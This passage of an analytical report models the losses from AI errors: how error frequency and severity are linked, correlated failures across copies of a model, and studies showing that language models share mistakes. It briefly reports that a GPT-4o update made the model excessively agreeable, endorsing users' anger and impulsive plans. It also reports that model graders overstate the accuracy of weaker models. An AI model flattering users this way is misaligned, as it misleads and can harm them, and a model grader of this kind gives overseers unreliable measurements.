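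Delay can also add to the damage. After the 1886 earthquake in Charleston, South Carolina, bricklayers' wages rose by 67%, and some homeowners put off replastering until wages came down. Rain or wind can further harm a damaged building while its owner waits.

The disaster figures are far below the tenfold increase in the repair example. If every repair on a bad day cost 20% to 50% more, instead of the excess errors costing ten times as much, the expected loss would be $11,050 to $12,625 a day. An expected loss of $34,750 a day requires errors that become much more harmful when nobody corrects them in time, such as a wrong drug dose that a pharmacist would normally catch.

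### Defaults and recoveries in credit

When a company defaults on a bond, investors usually recover part of their money. The loss on a bond portfolio therefore depends on the default rate, which corresponds to p, and on the share of each defaulted bond that investors lose, which corresponds to L. Altman, Brady and colleagues (2003), in *The Link Between Default and Recovery Rates*, studied about 1,300 defaulted bonds, mostly American, and found that recoveries, measured by the bond's market price just after default, fall when defaults rise.

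| Year | Default rate on high-yield bonds | Recovery per $100 of face value |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1987 | 1.34% | $62.00 |
| 1990 | 10.14% | $23.40 |
| 1993 | 1.11% | $56.60 |
| 1997 | 1.25% | $54.20 |
| 2001 | 9.80% | $25.50 |

From 1982 to 2001, the default rate alone explains 51% of the variation in recovery with a linear fit and up to 65% with a curve. In the linear fit, expected recovery falls from about 48% to 25% as the default rate rises from 1% to 10%.

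For the yearly figures, the product formula multiplies the average default rate of 3.50% by the average share lost of 58.2%, giving an expected loss of principal of 2.04% a year. Multiplying the two figures within each year and then averaging gives 2.27%, which is 12% higher. Altman and colleagues report a larger effect in simulations of a bank loan portfolio, where assuming that default rate and share lost were independent understated both the expected loss and value at risk by about 30%.

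The correction is only 12%, even though default and recovery rates are strongly correlated (about −0.7), because the share lost cannot exceed 100% and ranged only from 38% to 77% in these data. The damage from an AI error often has no such limit, so an equally strong correlation could have a much larger effect.

There are two main explanations for why the loss on each default tends to rise with the number of defaults. The first is a common factor, such as a recession, which makes more companies default and also lowers the value of their assets. The second is that few investors specialise in buying defaulted bonds, so many defaults at once depress the price. Altman and colleagues estimate that the supply of distressed and defaulted debt was about ten times the money available to buy it in both 1990–1991 and 2000–2001.

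The results favour limited demand as the explanation. Economic growth alone explains only about 9% of the variation in recovery, and removing recession years hardly changes the estimates. But the default rate partly reflects the state of the economy, and 20 yearly observations cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Spreading failures out or adding capacity reduces the damage per failure if the number of failures itself raises that damage. If a common factor raises both the number of failures and the damage per failure, neither step removes the link between them.

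One bankruptcy shows how much the kind of failure matters. Altman and colleagues leave the oil company Texaco out of their data. It filed for bankruptcy in 1987 for strategic reasons after losing a lawsuit, and its bonds kept more than 80% of their value. Including it would have added more than four percentage points to that year's default rate and raised the recovery rate to 82%, so a year with many defaults would also have had the highest recovery in the series. The overall relationship between default and recovery rates would still have been significant, but weaker.

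Banks' operational losses, which come from failures of processes, people and systems, are closer to AI errors than bond defaults are. Ballesteros Gómez, Garrido-Merchán and Pérez-Velasco (2026), in *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation*, simulated losses that become both more frequent and larger during periods of stress. A standard model that treats frequency and severity as independent understated the average loss in the worst 0.005% of cases by about 40%. The researchers built the link into the simulation, so the result shows how much a model can understate losses by ignoring such a link, not how common such links are.

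### Frequent but small insurance claims

In car insurance, by contrast, the average claim can get smaller as the number of claims rises. Garrido, Genest and Schulz (2015), in *Generalized linear models for dependent frequency and severity of insurance claims*, analysed collision claims at a large Canadian insurer from 2003 to 2005. Of 799,877 yearly policy records, 18,584 had one claim, 301 had two and ten had three. The average claim was 4,757 Canadian dollars on records with one claim, 4,121 on those with two and 3,600 on those with three. Garrido and colleagues explain that drivers who file several claims a year are typically involved in minor accidents.

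Their model multiplies the average claim size by exp(θ) for each additional claim. They estimate θ at −0.14, so each additional claim goes with a 13% lower average. If the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events) with mean ν, the expected total is

E[S] = ν × μ × exp[ν(exp(θ) − 1) + θ].

Here μ is a baseline claim size, before the reduction for the number of claims. With about 0.024 claims a year, the last factor is 0.87, which lowers the expected loss by 13%. But the baseline is about 15% higher than in a model that ignores the link between the number and size of claims, because nearly all the observed claims come from records with one claim and already include one reduction. The two changes almost cancel, so allowing for the link changed the expected loss by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 2% for any class of policy.

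A simple correlation between the number of claims and the average claim would have suggested the opposite relationship. The correlation is 0.68 if the average claim counts as zero on records without claims, mainly because those records have no claim cost. An operator would create the same false correlation by recording zero damage per error on days without errors. Among records with at least one claim, the correlation is −0.02, which is also uninformative because 98% of those records have exactly one claim.

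A negative link between the number of errors and the damage per error could have a larger effect on an AI system that makes many errors. Suppose the extra 10,000 errors on a bad day are formatting mistakes that cost $1 each, while the usual 500 still cost $10 each. A bad day then costs $15,000, and the expected loss is $5,500 a day. An operator who multiplied the average of 1,000 errors a day by the $10 cost of an ordinary day's errors would get $10,000, which overstates the expected loss by 82%.

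Home insurance can differ from car insurance. Garrido and colleagues point out that claims for flooding and sewer backup tend to be both frequent and large in the same neighbourhoods. Blier-Wong describes a negative link between claim frequency and size as typical, but the link can depend on the type of cover and on what the analyst compares. The Canadian data compare policyholders within a year, while the disaster and credit data compare events or years. Both patterns could occur in one AI system. Users who report many errors might report mostly small ones, while every error becomes more expensive on days when reports overwhelm the support staff.

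### Which cases go wrong

An average error rate says little about the expected loss if some cases matter much more than others. Suppose that a system handles 990,000 routine cases a day, in which an error costs $5, and 10,000 costly ones, in which an error costs $500. It makes 1,000 errors a day, an error rate of 0.1%. The expected loss depends on where those errors fall:

- If all the errors are in routine cases, it is $5,000 a day.
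- If the error rate is the same in both groups, it is $9,950.
- If all the errors are in costly cases, it is $500,000.

Unfamiliar cases may be both harder to get right and more harmful to get wrong. A model has fewer examples of a rare disease to learn from, and a late diagnosis may do more harm than a mistake about a common cold. High-stakes cases can also be easier than routine ones. For example, a large loan to a well-documented company may be easier to assess than a small one to a new business. Because the link can run in either direction, analysts have to measure error rates separately for high-stakes and routine cases in each use.

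Standard tests rarely provide this breakdown, since most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed do not distinguish levels of severity. A random sample of real cases may not be enough either. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten costly cases, and a system that gets 5% of costly cases wrong would still have a 60% chance of getting all ten right. A hospital or law firm would learn more by testing extra costly cases and weighting the results by how often such cases occur.

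Users also decide which cases the system sees. In the earlier example of routine and complicated requests, the complicated ones were 1% of the volume but caused $250,000 of the $252,000 expected daily loss. If careful users kept nine out of ten complicated requests away from the system, volume would fall by less than 1%, but the expected loss would fall to about $27,000. (The people who handled those requests instead would make errors of their own, which this figure leaves out.)

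This kind of caution makes past losses a poor guide to future ones. If users came to trust the system and sent it all their complicated requests, volume would rise by about 1% but the expected loss would rise ninefold. An operator who multiplied the old loss per request by the new volume would miss nearly all of the increase, even if the model had not changed.

Attackers select cases in the opposite way, by looking for the most valuable targets they can reach. Suppose 99% of accounts hold $1,000 and an attack on one succeeds half the time, while the other 1% hold $1 million and are better protected, so an attack succeeds only 5% of the time. An attempt gains $500 on average from a small account and $50,000 from a large one. Because the chance of success and the amount at stake are negatively related across all accounts, multiplying their averages gives about $5,400 per attempt, more than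 five times the true figure of $995 for attacks on accounts chosen at random. But if attackers choose the large accounts, the expected loss per attempt is about nine times the $5,400 estimate.

How selective attackers are depends on what they know and how much effort or money an attempt takes. Someone who sends the same fraudulent message to every account is close to choosing at random, while someone who can look up balances first will target the large accounts. In this example, the operator would have to cut the success rate on large accounts from 5% to 0.05% to make an attempt on one worth no more than an attempt on a small account.

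## Errors shared by many outputs

Most AI services use copies of one model to answer all their users. If the model learned a wrong fact in training, every copy has the same error, even though the copies run on different machines and may never communicate.

Engineers who design backup equipment have long dealt with the same problem. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on reliability, splits a shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why an item failed, and the coupling factor explains why several items failed with it. Looking for coupling factors, in Rausand's account, amounts to looking for similarities, such as the same software, the same procedures or the same maintenance staff. Copies of an AI model have several:

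- Weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's answers. A question that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest, whoever asks it.
- Updates. A new version can replace the old one for every user within days, so copies that were right last week can go wrong together.
- Prompts. An operator's standing instructions precede every request, and a mistake in them reaches all of that operator's users but nobody else's.
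- Tools and data. Agents that consult the same price database repeat its mistakes, even if they run different models.

Nagaraj and Lee give a similar list and propose that firms record and independently review each of these shared parts. A single copy of a model usually belongs to several groups at once, because it shares its weights with every other copy, its prompt with one company's copies and its tools with another group.

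OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 shows how quickly a fault can spread this way. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model excessively agreeable, to the point of endorsing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later wrote that its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had given favourable results, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. On 27 April the company changed the standing prompt to limit the problem, and this change reached every user as quickly as the fault had. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

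The update made each answer more likely to be wrong, but whether a particular user got a harmful one still depended on the question and on chance. In Rausand's mechanical example of the same pattern, humidity in a room makes all the gas detectors there more likely to fail, though normally not at the same moment. The simplest model of shared errors describes this pattern.

### A random error rate

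Suppose a system produces n outputs a day, and its error rate, q, varies from day to day around a long-run average, p. Within a day, each output is wrong with probability q, independently of the others.

The number of errors, K, varies partly through luck and partly because q varies. On a day with error rate q, luck gives K a variance of nq(1 − q), while the expected count is nq. The overall variance is the average of the luck term plus the variance of the expected count:

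Var(K) = E[nq(1 − q)] + Var(nq).

Let v be the variance of q. The average of q² is p² + v, so the luck term comes to n[p(1 − p) − v]. The variance of nq is n²v. Together they make

Var(K) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)v.

The error correlation, ρ, follows from the same quantities. Two outputs on the same day are both wrong with probability p² + v, compared with p² if they were unrelated, so the covariance of their errors is v. Each error on its own has variance p(1 − p), which makes ρ equal to v ÷ [p(1 − p)]. Substituting this into the variance gives

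Var(K) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The formula holds for any distribution of q. If q follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters a and b, then K follows the beta-binomial distribution, with p = a ÷ (a + b) and ρ = 1 ÷ (a + b + 1).

With a million outputs a day and an error rate of 0.1%, the average is 1,000 errors a day whatever the correlation. The spread is another matter:

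| Error correlation ρ | Standard deviation of daily errors | Effective number of outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 105 | 90,909 |
| 0.0001 | 318 | 9,901 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 3,161 | 100 |
| 1 | 31,607 | 1 |

The last row is the all-or-nothing fault from the opening example.

Even a correlation of 0.001 between errors makes the daily error count vary widely when a system produces a million outputs a day. With an average error rate of 0.1%, this correlation means that if one output is wrong, the chance that any other given output that day is also wrong is about 0.2%. The effect on each pair is small, but a million outputs contain about 500 billion pairs, so the daily error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1%, as large as its average. Under the beta-binomial model, the system makes fewer than 100 errors on about one day in ten and more than 4,600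 on one day in a hundred. If the errors were independent, it would exceed 1,075 on only one day in a hundred.

The right-hand column of the table shows how many independent outputs would give an equally precise estimate of the error rate. It is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes. With ρ = 0.001, a million outputs on one day carry the information of about 1,000 independent ones, and ten million carry hardly any more. An operator who counted 1,000 errors in a million outputs and assumed independence would put the long-run rate at 0.1%, give or take 0.003 percentage points. The true margin is about 0.1 points. Thirty days of data would be worth about 30,000 independent outputs, provided that each day's rate is unrelated to the last. A faulty update that stays in place for a week breaks that condition, and the week then counts for little more than a day.

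Small tests are unlikely to reveal a correlation of this size. In a test of 1,000 outputs, ρ = 0.001 raises the standard deviation of the error count from 1.0 to 1.4, a difference too small to notice in a single run. The shared part of the variance exceeds the independent part only beyond about 1/ρ outputs. Errors can therefore look independent in a test even though, at a thousand times the volume, shared causes account for nearly all the variation in the error count.

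### A threshold model from credit risk

Lenders face a similar problem when many borrowers default together. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, describes a model in which a borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes. The same construction works for AI outputs if each output has an unobserved score, X, and is wrong whenever the score falls below a threshold. Statisticians call such a score a latent variable. For output i it is

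Xᵢ = √r × Y + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ.

Y is a common factor that all outputs share in a period, such as the quality of the current update or the amount of hostile traffic. Zᵢ belongs to the individual output, for instance the difficulty of one question. Y and all the Z terms are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent correlation, r, is the correlation between the scores of any two outputs. (Vasicek writes ρ for it, a letter that already stands for the correlation between errors.)

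Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so that Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. To give an average error rate of p, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.1% it is −3.09. Once Y is known, the only remaining randomness is in Zᵢ, and the error rate for the period is

p(Y) = Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × Y] ÷ √(1 − r)).

A low Y pushes every score towards the threshold and raises the error rate for all outputs at once. Given Y the outputs are independent, so in a large volume their individual luck averages out and the share of wrong outputs comes very close to p(Y). The worst periods are therefore those with the lowest Y. To find the error rate exceeded in a share u of periods, Vasicek's result replaces Y with the value below which it falls with probability u:

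Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × Φ⁻¹(u)] ÷ √(1 − r)).

If p = 0.1%, r = 0.2 and u = 0.1%, both inverse values are −3.09 and √r is 0.447, so the numerator is −3.09 + 1.38 = −1.71. Dividing by √0.8, or 0.894, gives −1.91, and Φ(−1.91) is about 2.8%. In the worst 0.1% of periods, the system errs in at least 2.8% of its outputs, 28 times its average rate.

If each period is a day with a million outputs, that is 28,000 errors on one day every two or three years. At $10 per error, that day costs $280,000, or $2.35 million under the repair limit in the earlier example. Ordinary days give little warning of such a loss. The system makes fewer than 300 errors on the median day, and its error rate is below the long-run average on about three days in four.

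Because the distribution is so lopsided, an operator who knows only the mean and standard deviation can badly misjudge the worst days. Vasicek considers a large loan portfolio with a default probability of 1% and a latent correlation of 0.4. The loss that is exceeded in 0.1% of periods is 11.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 on a bell curve. A lender who relied on the bell curve would hold enough capital to cover defaults on about 10% of the loans, but under Vasicek's model it would need enough to cover about 31%.

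The latent correlation is the correlation between the unobserved scores, and it differs from ρ, the correlation between the errors themselves. When errors are rare, ρ is much smaller than the latent correlation, because two moderately correlated scores seldom both fall below a very low threshold. A latent correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.006 if the error rate is 0.1%, and about 0.08 if it is 10%. At the 0.1% error rate, using the latent correlation of 0.2 in the variance formula instead of ρ overstates the standard deviation of daily errors almost sixfold, at about 14,000 instead of 2,400. Using the ρ of 0.006 in the threshold formula instead of the latent correlation gives an error rate of 0.21% for the worst 0.1% of periods, instead of the correct 2.8%.

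Vasicek's shortcut of equating the share of losses with p(Y) works only if no small group of items dominates the total. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the sum of their squares has to be close to zero. A million equally important outputs meet this condition, but a system that drafts thousands of routine letters and a handful of billion-dollar contracts does not. Its total loss depends on chance errors in the contracts as well as on the common factor. For such cases, Vasicek suggests adding the sum of squared weights, times 1 − r, to the latent correlation.

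The formula may tolerate other departures from its assumptions. Vasicek reports a simulation of an actual bank's 479 loans, the largest of which made up 8.7% of the total, with widely varying default probabilities and fourteen common factors instead of one. The single-factor curve fitted the tail reasonably well. This is evidence that the formula can approximate a more complicated model, but the simulation did not compare it with the bank's actual losses. Nobody knows whether AI errors have a common factor with a bell-shaped distribution.

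### Common-cause failures in engineering

A nuclear plant may have two pumps for one job, expecting that both will rarely fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". Engineers model some of these causes individually. In an example that Rausand adapts, two pressure sensors can both miss dangerous pressure because solids have blocked their shared pipe or because someone has miscalibrated both, and engineers give each cause its own probability. The remaining shared causes are too many or too obscure to list, so analysts account for them with a single number.

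The beta-factor model is the most common way to model common-cause failures. It splits a component's failure rate into an independent part, for failures that affect only that component, and a common part, for failures that disable every component in the group. The model is named after β, the common part's share of the total rate, not after the beta distribution.

Suppose each of two sensors fails in 0.1% of emergencies, and 5% of those failures have a common cause that disables every sensor (β = 5%). The common cause then disables both sensors with probability 0.05 × 0.1%, or in one emergency in 20,000. If failures were independent, two sensors would both fail one time in a million, and three would all fail one time in a billion. With the common cause, adding a third sensor leaves the chance that all fail at about one in 20,000.

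Rausand reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, includes a checklist of about 40 questions for choosing β, on matters such as physical separation, design differences and staff training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on the signals. These ranges are for hardware whose designers tried to keep the parts separate. When a second copy of an AI model checks the first copy's answers, both have the same weights, so β for the pair could be far higher.

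In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the approach to software in digital control systems. They stress that analysts have to identify what couples redundant software components, and they report a lack of operational data for estimating the model's parameters.

Rausand points out that the model can mislead an operator who is trying to reduce shared failures. It usually holds the total failure rate fixed, so lowering β raises the rate of independent failures. If better separation cuts β from 5% to 1%, the independent part of a 0.1% failure rate rises from 0.095% to 0.099%, although the components are no worse. Expressing the shared part as a fraction of the independent part instead of the total avoids this, because reducing shared failures then lowers the total failure rate.

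A larger limitation is that a common-cause failure in this model always disables the whole group. Real faults often affect only some outputs, as the GPT-4o update did. The alpha-factor model allows for this by giving each possible number of simultaneous failures its own probability, which is manageable for four pumps but not for a million outputs.

The effect of model choice is easiest to see when everything else is the same. For rare errors, β is nearly equal to ρ, so all the models can describe a system with a million outputs a day, an average of 1,000 errors and an error correlation of 0.001. The single-factor model needs a latent correlation of about 0.065 to match that error correlation.

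| Model | Errors exceeded on 1% of days | Errors exceeded on 0.1% of days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent errors, ρ = 0 | 1,075 | 1,100 |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.001 | 1,075 | 1,100 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.001 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| Single-factor, r = 0.065 | 4,900 | 8,600 |

The three models with shared errors have the same mean and the same standard deviation, about 1,000 errors. In the beta-factor model, however, errors look independent except on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years, when all million outputs are wrong. The other two models spread the shared errors over many moderately bad days. These two differ mainly in the extreme tail, and the gap widens as the correlation rises. With ρ at 0.006, the error rate exceeded in 0.01% of periods is 3.5% in the beta-binomial model and 5.5% in the single-factor model.

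So even an exact estimate of ρ does not determine the worst losses, which also depend on what a shared fault does. A broken prompt that turns every answer into nonsense resembles the beta-factor model, and a subtly worse update resembles a model with a random error rate. If a system is exposed to both, its risk model needs a separate term for total failure, because a distribution fitted to ordinary variation does not reliably predict it.

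### Why a larger fleet does not average out a shared fault

Insurers and banks rely on size to make losses predictable. If errors are independent, a company with 256 agents can hold a smaller reserve per agent than a company with one, since a bad episode for one agent usually coincides with ordinary episodes for the rest. Nagaraj and Lee test how far this works for the customer-service agents in their simulation. They calculate the reserve per agent needed to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level, excluding the irreversible transfers that dominated their figures for single episodes.

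| Fleet | Buffer per agent |
|---|---:|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on a shared base model | $782 |

The expected loss is $59 per agent. As the fleet grows, the buffer per agent falls toward $59 if the agents are independent, but levels off well above $59 if they share a model. At 256 agents, the buffer for agents on a shared model is about five times the buffer for independent agents.

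Dividing the earlier variance formula by n² shows why. The variance of the share of outputs that are wrong is

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n].

The second term in the brackets comes from errors specific to one output, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The first term comes from shared causes and doesn't contain n. Adding an agent therefore helps to average out the output-specific errors, but the new agent uses the same base model and is exposed to the same faults.

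Nagaraj and Lee prove a corresponding result for expected shortfall. In their numerical example, a shared fault occurs with probability 3% and makes every agent lose one unit, while each agent's own errors add an average loss of 0.15 units. The expected loss is 0.18 units per agent. In a very large fleet, the agents' own errors average out to 0.15, and all the shared faults fall within the worst 5% of cases, making up three-fifths of them. The average loss in those worst cases is therefore 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75 units per agent. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, so adding more agents would barely have lowered it.

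Nagaraj and Lee explain the $782 by saying that failures in the shared fleet nearly coincide, so it earns no credit for diversification. But the buffer in their own figures is 65% lower than for a single agent, so diversification does help. The benefit comes from how their simulation decides which agents come under attack. It uses the single-factor model with an average attack rate of 3% and a latent correlation of 0.55. By Vasicek's formula, the share of a large fleet under attack passes 41% in the worst 1% of periods, which is far more than 3% but also far from the whole fleet. The corresponding correlation between attacks on two agents is about 0.21, which makes 256 agents equivalent to about five independent ones.

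The size of the gap follows from those assumed numbers. Keeping the attack rate at 3% and changing only the latent correlation gives quite different results:

| Latent correlation | Share of agents under attack, exceeded in 1% of periods |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.55 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 67% |

The argument that a shared part remains in a large fleet holds for any correlation above zero. The factor of five depends on the size of the correlation, and Nagaraj and Lee did not estimate their value of 0.55 from real agents.

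Adding copies does not reduce the shared part, so an operator who wants to reduce it has to change what the copies share. One option is to divide the work between two models. If each handled half the outputs in the opening example and failed completely on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, the operator would lose $5 million on about one day in 500 and $10 million on one day in a million. The expected loss would still be $10,000 a day, but the standard deviation would fall from $316,000 to about $224,000. The expected shortfall for the worst 1% of days would remain $1 million, because all the losses would still fall on those days.

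Splitting the work therefore makes the largest loss much rarer but shared faults twice as frequent. Splitting helps most when each error costs more in a large cluster. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the two models failing independently. If both use the same faulty database, or learned the same mistake from the same training data, the $10 million loss will occur more often. If one fault in ten affects both models, the operator would lose $10 million about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often as if the models failed independently.

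## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Splitting work between two models, or having one model check another, helps most if the models fail on different cases. In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and researchers have since measured how often AI models make the same mistakes.

### Why separate checkers fail on the same cases

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such versions will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others.

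Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a randomly chosen checker fails on it. Two checkers chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². If p is the average of θ over all inputs, the overall probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

If errors were independent, the joint error probability would be p² with no additional term, which requires every input to be equally hard. The algebra is the same as for an error rate that varies by day, except that here it varies by input.

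Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two checkers fails on half of them. On the other 99%, each fails 0.505% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 1%. Both checkers fail on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.00505² of inputs, or about 0.25%, which is 25 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. When the first checker fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 1% to 25%. With a third checker of the same kind, all three would fail on 0.125% of inputs, instead of one in a million.

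Majority votes are less reliable when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on one input in 5,000 on average, but all the failures fall on about 1% of inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote then needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across real inputs, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable.

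If more than half of all checkers fail on an input, adding checkers to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely. On an input that 60% of checkers get wrong, a single checker fails 60% of the time and a majority of nine fails 73% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting lowers the average failure rate if no input causes more than half of all checkers to fail. An average failure rate below one half does not guarantee that improvement.

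### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and all but four gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time.

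Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe came from gaps in the students' mathematical knowledge rather than from the specification. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. Yet this fault made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Programs can contain the same mistake and still fail on different inputs, depending on the rest of their code.

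Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were still, on average, about ten times more reliable than single programs. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an operator cannot assume that a particular group will perform like the average.

Choosing deliberately different methods may do better than relying on different people. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the theory to versions that teams develop in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and its own average failure rate, p₁ or p₂. The probability that both versions fail is then

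p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance can be negative, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. In the earlier example, if each checker still finds 1% of inputs hard but the two sets do not overlap, both checkers fail on 0.0076% of inputs, slightly fewer than if their errors were independent. If half of each set overlaps, both fail on 0.13%. The benefit depends mostly on how many hard inputs the two methods share, and different methods may still share many.

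N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if copies of one model write all the versions, the versions will probably have more in common than programs written by 27 different students.

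### Agreement between language models

Littlewood and colleagues point out that engineers could rarely estimate θ(x), because doing so takes many independently developed programs. Researchers who study language models have an advantage here, since public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two leaderboards and a set of ratings that they collected themselves:

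- On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.
- On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. The agreement rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.
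- Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs. Kim and colleagues labelled 450 of the pairs by hand and found that the models' deviations from the human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65.

The agreement rates for the two leaderboards count only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two models fail on the same question. An operator who compares two models' answers needs both the joint failure rate and the agreement rate, because an error stays hidden only if both models give the same wrong answer. In the example with hard inputs, both checkers fail on 0.25% of inputs. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses errors on 0.15% of inputs. If the checkers failed independently and chose their wrong answers at random from three options, it would miss errors on about 0.003%.

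More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an agreement rate about 13 percentage points higher than an average pair. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy had a smaller estimated effect of about 5 points, while sharing a developer or a basic architecture added about 7 or 8 points each. Kim and colleagues note that a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which also took the models' answer probabilities into account, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

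Models bought from two suppliers can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Shared mistakes also distort measurements of the error rate, because developers often use one model to grade another. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and the grading model gets ten wrong. On eight of the ten, both give the same wrong answer, and the grader marks it correct. On the other two, the first model is right and the grader marks it wrong. The measured error rate is then 14% instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also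 understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. An operator who takes p from such a grader may therefore start with too low an error rate, even before considering any link between p and the other factors.

The résumé ratings show how shared errors can concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit, and accurate rankings would also have left them without interviews. But twenty mistaken rejections of one applicant can do more harm than one mistaken rejection each for twenty applicants, most of whom would get an interview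 elsewhere.

### What a vote among models adds

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much information a panel of nine models provides. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

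The nine models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of effective votes follows from the formula for the effective number of outputs, with judges in place of outputs:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and on RewardBench, in which a model picks the better of two answers.

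| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model | Predicted vote with independent errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the number of effective votes on the main test, but asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Methods that gave more weight to the more accurate models closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the prediction that assumed independent errors. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI.

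As in Kim and colleagues' data, using models from different developers did little to prevent shared errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was only 0.05 higher when the models came from the same developer. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. A panel with only the best model from each developer had 1.9 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

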